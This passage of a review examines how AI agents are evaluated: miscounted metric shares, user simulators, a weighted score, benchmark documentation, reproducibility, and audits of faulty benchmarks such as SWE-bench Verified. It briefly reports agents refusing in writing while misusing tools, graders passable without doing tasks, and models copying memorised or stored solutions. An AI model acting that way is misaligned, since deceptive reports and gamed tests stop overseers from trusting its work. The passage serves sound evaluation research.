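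The percentages may have different denominators. A chart in the appendix covers 138 papers and shows shares of all the papers examined next to shares of those that met a quality threshold. If the overall rates describe all 138 papers and the group rates describe only the 84 that met the threshold, then about 115 papers have technical metrics, including 73 to 81 of the 84, and the rates are consistent. The human-centred rates are also consistent on this reading.

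But this explanation doesn't make the 15% consistent with the group rates. If 96% of academic papers have a technical metric and 34% have a human-centred one, at least 30% must have both, because the two shares add up to 130%. For industry papers, the same calculation gives at least 44%. At least 25 of the 84 papers should therefore have both kinds of metric, but 15% is only 13 papers out of 84, or 21 out of 138. Either the 15% or the group rates must be wrong, and anyone relying on them would need to recount from the coded records that accompany the paper.

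The paper also has careless errors in its references. It dates an article about health systems' plans for 2025 to February 2016, and credits a news story about a delivery company's swearing chatbot to an engineering journal. These errors don't change any of the paper's percentages, but they are a reason to be less confident in its arithmetic.

The main finding, that technical metrics are far more common than human-centred ones, holds whichever figures are used, but the size of the gap is less certain. If the group rates are correct, between 34% and 57% of the 84 papers have a human-centred metric, and "few" seems a slight exaggeration.

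Another problem is that the team counted papers as human-centred even when a language model imitated the user. The first question in that part of the checklist asks whether "human users (or proxies)" took part, and such a model is a proxy. The team did flag these papers separately.

τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, shows how much this lets in. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, describe how it works. A language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. No person takes part, and nothing about the customer's experience enters the score. On a literal reading of the checklist, a paper using τ-bench would still get a yes.

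The share of papers in which a person actually used the agent is therefore probably lower than the human-centred share. The team also did not count informal impressions from users, which has a smaller effect in the other direction.

### Later counts

Several later papers repeat the review's figures without making a new count, so readers may mistake them for independent findings. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, quotes the 83%, 30% and 15% figures as evidence that benchmark success and practical value have diverged. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, also quotes the review's figures but misreports two of them: that 30% of papers consider human-centred "or" economic questions, though the review gives 30% for each, and that only a minority consider safety, though the review gives 53%.

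Other researchers did new counts, but of different things. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers on validating agents, published between January 2019 and March 2026. They gave each paper one main subject:

- 105 papers were mainly about behaviour, usually whether the agent completes its tasks.
- 61 were about safety.
- 47 were about systems of several agents.
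- 35 were about regulation and assurance.
- 14, or 5.3%, were about whether evidence stays valid as an agent's tools, memory and surroundings change.

The 5.3% is close to the earlier review's 5% partly by coincidence, because the two reviews counted different things. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues counted papers with any measurement over time, while Mirto and colleagues applied a much stricter test and counted only papers mainly about change over time. Mirto and colleagues' scheme also has no category for the people who use agents, so it can't be used to check the 30%.

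*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) maps 557 studies of agents published up to July 2026. Most emphasise accuracy and similar scores, and researchers assess the effect on clinical workflow less consistently. The evidence comes mainly from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient records and small panels of experts. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* finds that developers of conversational agents pay attention to usability, while those who build diagnostic agents concentrate on accuracy, and that hardly anyone reports what happened to patients.

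*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do scientific research, sorts representative evaluations by the strength of the claim they can support. Most test whether the output is correct. The survey places only two at the level that relates results to people's performance or judgements. One, RE-Bench, compares agents with human experts on the same tasks, so it measures people as competitors, not users. In the other, Scideator, 22 researchers rated how well a tool supported their creativity.

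The later reviews agree about the direction of the imbalance but don't supply a better number. Published papers may also understate how often people are involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams that build agents most often evaluate them by having a person check the work, and that this is somewhat more common for deployed agents than for prototypes. But that person is acting as a grader, so a team can learn that 90% of the outputs are acceptable without learning whether the checking is exhausting or whether customers have stopped using the agent.

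### Benchmarks with people in them

A few recent benchmarks record how people work with an agent. For *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects and video producers. Each brought real problems from their job and spent two recorded sessions of about an hour working on them with Claude, plus other AI tools if they wanted. They then rated the collaboration and the output from 1 to 5.

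Two annotators traced what happened to 692 of the agents' contributions. People used 65.9% of them unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Much of this happened where the agent couldn't see it. One architect asked Claude for a room layout, then rebuilt the walls in a design program, keeping the zoning but fixing how people would move through the lobby. A test that stopped when Claude delivered the layout would not have recorded these changes.

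Hayati and colleagues compare *Kolab* with six other benchmarks of long professional tasks, and only one of the six includes collaboration between a person and an agent. They chose the six to show what was new about *Kolab*, so the comparison is at best a rough indication of how few benchmarks include such collaboration.

*Kolab* also shows how hard it is to get useful ratings from people. Participants gave the collaboration a 5 in 54.9% of sessions and a 4 in another 29.7%, which leaves little room for a better agent to score higher. Because everyone worked with Claude, the ratings also can't show whether people would have preferred a model from another family.

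*Kolab* does compare model families on how well they predict the professionals' reactions, and mostly they do it poorly. GPT-6's predictions of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's only 0.08. The models also overestimated how satisfied people were, so for now developers who want to know whether users are satisfied have to ask them.

High trust ratings are a good sign only if the agent deserves the trust, because people who trust wrong code will ship it. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark with human participants, reports average trust of 4.09 for the AI's code suggestions and 4.22 for its explanations, and presents these ratings as evidence of a partnership. But averages can't show whether users trust the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call trust calibration.

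### Models that play the user

Recruiting people is slow, so most interactive benchmarks use a language model as the user. In τ-bench the simulated customer only talks. In τ²-bench, as *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) explains, the customer can also act on the same system as the agent. *RealCLI* (2026) simulates a user for agents that work through a command line. *HAS-Bench* (2026) varies how much the human takes part, from full automation to close involvement, and tracks how many steps the human takes. By default GPT-4.1 plays the human, and it also judges the results. Real people only checked a sample of the scenarios for realism.

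*JarvisBench* (2026) audited 69 agent benchmarks for cases where a decision that belongs to the user, such as a preference or a permission, comes up only after the agent has started work. An agent can't solve such a task by reasoning alone, because only the user has the missing information. These tasks improve on ones that specify everything in advance, but they test whether the agent uses human judgement well and don't measure what the user thinks of the agent.

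Even research on how people work with agents can lack human participants. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) offers four measures of how data analysts and agents work together, all computed from logs. The measures respond correctly when the researchers deliberately change something, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no human participants and that real analysts may behave differently.

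To test how well models stand in for people, Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all the details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining as a person would. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

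To sum up the differences, Zhou and colleagues average six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D scores compare how simulators and people communicate, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, after grouping tasks by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, with 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek's weakest score was 45.1, for communication style.

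Models that simulate users also rate agents more highly than people do. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people found the agent by 55% of the rating scale, and the overall score by 18%. This affects how to read the 84-paper review, which counted ratings by a model imitating a user as human-centred.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria talked to a GPT-4o agent. According to Caban's summary of the results, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Tests with simulators understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, which suggests that the "easy mode" Zhou and colleagues describe doesn't apply everywhere. The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers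 of Standard American English, and the simulators were also less accurate for them.

A 9-point swing is larger than many of the gaps developers advertise between their own models and their rivals'. So the scores of two agents that faced different simulated customers are not really comparable, even on the same tasks.

### Whether the missing measures matter

Technical scores can be a poor guide to how people experience an agent, so leaving people out of an evaluation to save time can miss that experience. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that the pass-or-fail score was largely unrelated to how people rated the quality of the interaction. The link seems stronger in software engineering, where *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports a moderate positive correlation between benchmark gains and changes in user ratings when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

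Jafari Meimandi and colleagues support their case with examples from health care, finance and retail, where they argue that technically strong systems failed because nobody had measured trust, fit with existing work or change over time. These examples are weaker evidence than the count. Some of the evidence predates today's language model agents, including a 2021 article on tools for detecting covid and a 2021 study of self-diagnosis chatbots.

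Other incidents in its references look like ordinary errors. McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering after mistakes with orders, and an airline was held responsible for bad advice that its chatbot gave a passenger. Realistic accuracy tests might have caught both problems, but a trust survey might not have, since people may well trust a chatbot that gives wrong information about refunds in a confident tone.

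The examples are also all failures. To show that human-centred testing prevents failure, someone would have to compare projects that did it with similar projects that didn't.

The productivity claims being criticised are no better supported. Shukla goes through three cases publicised by McKinsey. A bank reportedly cut the time and effort of updating old software by more than half, a market research firm expected a productivity gain of over 60%, and relationship managers at another bank became 20% to 60% more productive when drafting credit memos. The market research firm's figure is a "potential" gain, and the credit memo result comes from a proof of concept. Shukla notes that the software case has no figures on developers' trust, but a public summary is partly an advertisement, and the companies may have measured things they didn't publish.

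### A score with four parts

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose to correct the imbalance with a single effectiveness score:

U = w<sub>T</sub>T + w<sub>H</sub>H + w<sub>R</sub>R + w<sub>C</sub>C

T is the technical score, H the human-centred score, R the score for stability over time, and C the score for context, such as how well the agent fits existing work and rules. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The authors say that evaluators now set the weight on T, w<sub>T</sub>, close to 1 and ignore the other scores. For high-stakes uses they suggest weights of 0.3 for T, 0.25 for H, 0.2 for R and 0.25 for C, adjusted for the field and its tolerance of risk.

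These four parts differ from the four kinds of metric they counted in the literature. Safety and economic value are no longer separate items, which is odd for a score aimed at hospitals and banks.

Their example is an agent with T = 0.9 and with H and R both at 0.2, which they say would score 0.55. These three parts contribute 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.36, so context must contribute the other 0.19. That requires C = 0.76, a value they don't state. Depending on C, the same agent could score anything from 0.36 to 0.61.

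The choice of weights can also decide which agent wins. Take two made-up agents that differ only in their technical and human-centred scores:

| | T | H | R | C | U with the suggested weights | U with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.64 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Agent B wins with the suggested weights and Agent A wins with the alternative, though both sets look reasonable. Agent A is 0.2 ahead on T and 0.3 behind on H, so it wins whenever w<sub>T</sub> is more than 1.5 times w<sub>H</sub>. A vendor who set the weights after seeing the scores could often decide which agent wins.

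A weighted sum also lets an agent's strengths make up for any weakness. An agent that scores 0 on the human-centred part (H) and 1 on everything else gets 0.75, and beats an agent that scores 0.7 throughout. If H = 0 means that nurses refuse to use the agent, it shouldn't rank higher. A minimum score for each part would prevent this. The paper suggests accounting for interactions between the parts, for instance when a financial agent changes quickly and its users misjudge how far to trust it, but the formula doesn't include any.

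The formula makes people write down their priorities, which may be its main benefit. Publishing the four scores separately would be even better, because buyers could then apply their own weights.

### Objections to measuring people

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues defend human-centred metrics against the objection that they are too subjective. They argue that subjective experience decides whether people adopt a system, and that instruments such as NASA-TLX have correlated strongly with results in deployment. The τ-bench experiment offers some independent support, since it found that human opinion about an agent is fairly consistent, at least on average. On the Eval score, which measures how closely two sets of ratings match, separate groups of people scored 97.4 out of 100 against one another, while the simulators in the main results scored between 61.6 and 78.3 against people. Their argument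 is weaker for the 82% of human-centred measures that didn't use a validated instrument, and for any survey in which nearly everyone answers 4 or 5.

Some researchers would rather leave safety and governance to regulators. Most already seem to reject that view, since 53% of the papers in the review include safety metrics. The review argues that early design decisions shape how a system behaves, so waiting for regulation means reacting too late.

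A more serious objection is that these evaluations take money and time. The authors suggest starting with one basic metric for each of the four parts and adding more later, and they argue that finding problems early saves rework. Money is probably not the obstacle for a large developer, since the participants in *Kolab* received $100 each, or $5,000 in total before bonuses, for 100 recorded sessions. Time is a bigger problem. A developer can rerun an automated benchmark overnight whenever a model changes, but repeating a study like *Kolab* would mean recruiting people and scheduling sessions again, and customers may be using the next version by the time the results arrive.

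The last objection is that fields differ too much for one framework. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) notes that researchers in medicine rate how empathetically an AI system communicates with patients, while those in education rate whether an AI tutor gives students enough support and encouragement. Neither measure makes much sense for an agent that fixes software. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* also argues that meaningful evaluation has to fit the setting and involve experts from the field.

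Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a small common core with additions for each field. They compare this to safety standards, which differ between aerospace and pharmaceuticals but share a structure. A common core could work for something as general as workload, which a nurse and a programmer can both report on the same questionnaire. But it wouldn't make total scores comparable, because hospitals and shops would choose their own metrics and weights, and a 0.6 in one would mean something different from a 0.6 in the other.

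## Scoring benchmarks for documentation and reproducibility

Paper reviews show how common a practice is across the field, but choosing between two benchmarks requires information about each one. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to grade individual AI benchmarks against a list of good practices.

### How *BetterBench* grades a benchmark

The team drew its list from earlier research, including guides to benchmarking in fields such as bioinformatics, and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. It has 46 criteria, which cover four stages of a benchmark's life:

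- Design, such as whether the developers define the ability they are testing and report how well people do.
- Implementation, such as whether the code works and a script reproduces the published results.
- Documentation, such as whether the developers discuss limitations and report statistical significance.
- Maintenance, such as whether anyone still checks the code and answers users' questions.

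A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. The team considers an average of 10 reasonably good. At least two authors independently scored each of 24 benchmarks, then agreed on a final score. The final scores don't show how often the scorers disagreed at first. That could matter because one criterion is whether the developers define what they are testing, and Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed on a similar question barely more often than they would have by chance.

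Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The other eight test more specialised systems.

| Average score | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| The 16 for foundation models | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| The 8 for other systems | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

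The benchmarks scored lowest on implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for replicating their original results, four had a script for only some of those results, and three had one for all of them.

Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty. The other ten (42%) reported at least one of these, whereas Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of conference papers. Reuel and colleagues favoured widely used benchmarks, so popular benchmarks may be better than average in this respect. But the sample is small, and a benchmark could count towards the 42% by reporting repeated runs alone.

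MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, received the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers reported results on the two side by side when introducing models such as Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Safety Institute, also included both.

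### What the score leaves out

All 46 criteria have equal weight, so naming a contact person earns as many points as supplying a script that reproduces the results. GPQA's higher score therefore doesn't make its results twice as trustworthy as MMLU's. Developers could also raise their score by meeting the easiest criteria first. The team accepts this but argues that a benchmark improved in this way is still better than one that meets no criteria. That is a fair defence of the list as advice to developers, but it doesn't help a reader who uses the scores to rank benchmarks.

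The scores also don't cover construct validity, which the team says would take experts in each field to assess. A benchmark can have faulty questions or wrong answer keys without getting a lower score.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) sorts the *BetterBench* questions by whether they help a user decide whether to rely on a benchmark, help a researcher reproduce its results, or both. A hospital choosing a model cares mostly about whether it can rely on the benchmark, so it could be misled by a high score that came mostly from the reproducibility questions.

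The grades are also getting old. On its website, the BetterBench team promises a "living database" that developers can apply to join by filling in a checklist, but in September 2026 the site's front page still described 24 benchmarks. The conference's abstract for *BetterBench* gives different totals, 40 practices and 25 benchmarks, probably from an earlier draft.

A later and much larger study, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), applied the idea to code benchmarks. It presents a 55-item checklist and a survey of 672 benchmarks, and finds that benchmarking practice has not kept up with the growing awareness of quality problems.

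### What agent papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

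They then scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP). Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five kinds of disclosure.

| What the paper should disclose | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, including the test environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
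| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost in tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the agents. This makes scores hard to compare, because one agent may have used a hundred times as much computing as another to get the same result.

None of the papers fully specified the test environment either. Agents usually work inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system with the files and programs the task needs. Several papers identified their container by a tag, a name that someone can later attach to a different container. A digest is safer because it is computed from the container's contents and changes if they do.

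This was a pilot, and one person scored each paper once. For two of the agent papers, that person had only the abstract and the code repository, so those scores may be too low. The scoring was also inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state their sampling method and number of attempts and leave out the inference engine for their open models, but SWE-bench got half a mark for settings and AgentBench got full marks. The MBPP and SWE-bench papers both give figures on training compute, but MBPP got full marks for cost and SWE-bench got none.

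Fixing these inconsistencies would not close the gap between the groups. Even if all four older papers had scored zero on cost, they would still average 0.53. Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly blame the harness category for the agents' low average, but without it that average would be slightly lower, at 0.36. They also stress that they scored what each paper disclosed, so a paper with a low score may still describe careful work.

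*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. The developers of 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined published scores rather than the papers that introduce benchmarks, covering about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider reported results. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' entries included none.

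These figures describe a database that includes automated copies of leaderboards, so it could be missing settings that developers mention in an appendix. The missing settings may still matter, because scores often differ between organisations. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had measured the same thing, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise.

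### What someone needs to reproduce an agent result

An engineer who wants to check a published score for a coding agent would need the following, most of which appears in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template.

1. The exact model version. A name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias, and the provider can point it at a newer model without telling anyone.
2. The date of access, which helps if the authors recorded only an alias. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) gives both, noting that in July 2026 "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash.
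3. The benchmark version and list of tasks. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and the Verified version has 500.
4. The harness, down to the version of its code, with the system prompt, the tools and the rule for when the agent stops.
5. The container image, identified by its digest.
6. The sampling settings, including temperature, answer length, any seed and, for a model the authors ran themselves, the inference engine.
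7. The number of attempts at each task, and how the authors combined them.
8. The budget, meaning the limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and the hardware.
9. The version of the grader, and how it treated runs that crashed or produced no answer.

Allowing more attempts can double a benchmark score. In their survey of automated research, Zhang and colleagues give the example of MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it earned at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. Readers can't calculate one figure from the other. If every attempt had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, the agent would have earned at least one in about 77% of competitions. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because the agent kept succeeding at the same competitions.

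Grading can change a score even when the agent's work stays the same. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks under different rules. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the choice of grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and changed whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out ahead. The largest shift, 20.9 points, was on MLE-bench, but a difference was expected there because one rule counted only gold medals and the other counted every result above the median. Scores moved by a point or less on two simpler tests, one of short programs and the other of science questions.

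How a benchmark counts missing answers can change the gap between agents' scores. Two agents using the same version of GPT-4o attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One submitted nothing for 50 tasks and the other submitted nothing for four. Their scores differ by 15.6 points if missing answers count as failures, and by 13.3 points if missing answers don't count.

Masters and colleagues also checked 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. The team therefore wants researchers to publish the full record of each run, including every action the agent took.

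The records can also show behaviour that a score misses. In the records from GAP, a safety benchmark, the agent's written reply counted as safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of them (20.6%) the agent had used a tool in a forbidden way. In nearly all of those 1,002 cases, it refused in writing while misusing the tool.

### Attempts to rerun published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat experiments from two 2024 software engineering conferences. They began with 85 papers that used language models, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Of those 69, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run.

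They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500, and checked whether the published values fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. Two studies passed on most values but not all, and three failed on most or all.

The largest gap was in a study of translating code from one programming language to another. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but the reruns produced between 45.6% and 55.3%. Another study had found that a method for summarising code beat a simpler one. In the reruns, the method was still slightly ahead on Java but behind on Python and PHP, which changes the study's conclusion.

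The original results may still have been right. The translation paper didn't say which version of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one and may have tested a different model. They also deliberately didn't ask the original researchers for help. The test was also strict. In a study of software that reads computer logs, a published value of 0.857 counted as a failure because the lowest new result was 0.862.

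The 18 papers had ordinary problems that authors can avoid: six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of software they relied on, and five had errors in the code. Five papers also depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, which was beyond the authors' control.

Some of the papers had a conference badge certifying that reviewers had found their materials reusable, but about a year later, roughly half of these didn't meet the badge's requirements. Some may never have met them, and the materials for others may have stopped working since. A *BetterBench* score could also go out of date, since a script that works on the day of grading may not work a year later.

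### When the model is gone

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how often biomedical papers use language models that have been retired or soon will be. They searched abstracts for named models and compared publication dates with the providers' retirement dates. They found 8,931 uses of a model in 5,242 papers. In about 42% of these uses, the provider had retired the model by publication or had scheduled its retirement within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

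Nobody tried to rerun the studies, so these are not failed replications. Wolfrath and colleagues counted any model without an announced retirement date, including GPT-4o, as if it would stay available, so the true share could be higher.

Even results from open models, whose weights anyone can download, can be hard to reproduce if researchers depend on a company to run the models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Someone with enough hardware could run the withdrawn models elsewhere, but a different inference engine can change the results, as the GSM8K experiment with two engines showed.

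Sarkar also tried to include a ninth model, from DeepSeek, but got no successful answers from it. The likely cause was a time limit in Sarkar's own software, but nobody can check because the service has since withdrawn that model too.

*CARE-MH* (2026) revisits three mental health benchmarks and finds that one is no longer fully reproducible because providers have withdrawn the models that graded its answers. When newer models graded the same answers, the scores changed substantially on nearly every measure. A new chatbot graded by the newer models therefore can't be compared fairly with the scores published for older chatbots. A fair comparison would require regrading the old answers, which is possible only if the original researchers kept them.

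*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* comes with a published log of every model call, so anyone can check the analysis by recomputing the results without the models. But others still can't find out whether the same model would give the same answers again.

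## Audits of the test items and graders

Even a fully documented benchmark can mark right answers wrong. To find such faults, auditors check the questions, the answer key and the grading software. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a software agent that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a serious fault in about a quarter of them. Earlier audits relied mostly on people and covered far fewer benchmarks.

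### Wrong answer keys

MMLU, the set of exam questions that got the lowest *BetterBench* score, still contained errors in 2024, when Gema and colleagues re-annotated it and found them in 6.49% of the items, according to Wang and colleagues. As with GSM8K, such errors matter most once the leading models score above 90%.

In December 2026, researchers were still finding wrong answer keys in MMLU. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases. The 63 wrong keys amount to 1.2% of the questions tested, but the true share is probably higher, since this method misses any wrong key that the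 models agree with, perhaps because they memorised it.

A related method starts with questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and a person reviews it. Stanford University (2025) reports that 84% of the questions this method flagged across nine benchmarks were in fact flawed.

### Agent benchmarks checked by hand

Agents' work is harder to grade than multiple-choice answers because it includes things like edited files, bookings or working programs. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements for grading it correctly, task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid when agents can solve it if and only if they have the target ability. The outcome is valid when the grader passes agents if and only if they have done the task.

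They wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in what they reported. The team picked well-known benchmarks that covered a range of abilities, so seven in ten is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general. The flaws moved scores in both directions:

- In τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents, some requests are deliberately impossible, and the grader only checks that nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.
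- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors. Its automatic checks covered too few kinds of input, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not properly separate agents from the tests that graded them. An agent could in principle score 100% without doing any of the jobs.
- OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Real websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and understated one agent's score there by 28 points.

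LLM judges also make errors. The team's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a test of web browsing, whose judge did not detect that 45 + 8 is not 63.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can attack websites with known weaknesses. One of its graders had counted attacks as successful when there were only signs of an attempt. The repairs removed an overestimate of 33 points. In a safety test, this kind of error makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

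### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified itself came from an audit. The original SWE-bench (2023) took reported bugs from 12 open-source Python projects and graded models' repairs with the tests the projects' programmers had written. Many of those tests were unfair to models, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed.

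By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

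- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a model scoring 80.9% had little room left for real progress.

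The audit also found contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Contamination adds to the problem of narrow tests, since a model trained on the original repair may produce the function name that a test requires, while a skilled programmer who hasn't seen the repair would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the software's later release notes.

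On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI has an interest in how people see a test it competes on, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which turned out to have similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude. One of the main faults was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

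OpenAI later reported its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

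By then the best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, some of those passes must be on broken tasks, probably in part because some tests are lenient. Copying may also explain some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

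### An agent that audits benchmarks

OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks took a lot of expert time. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, a two-step system that needs only a benchmark's name and web address.

First, an evidence collector downloads the data and code. Benchmarks store their tasks in different ways, from a folder of files to a single line in a spreadsheet, so the collector writes and runs a script that converts them to one format. Each task gets a record with its instructions, the reference answer, and the location of the grading code and any other files.

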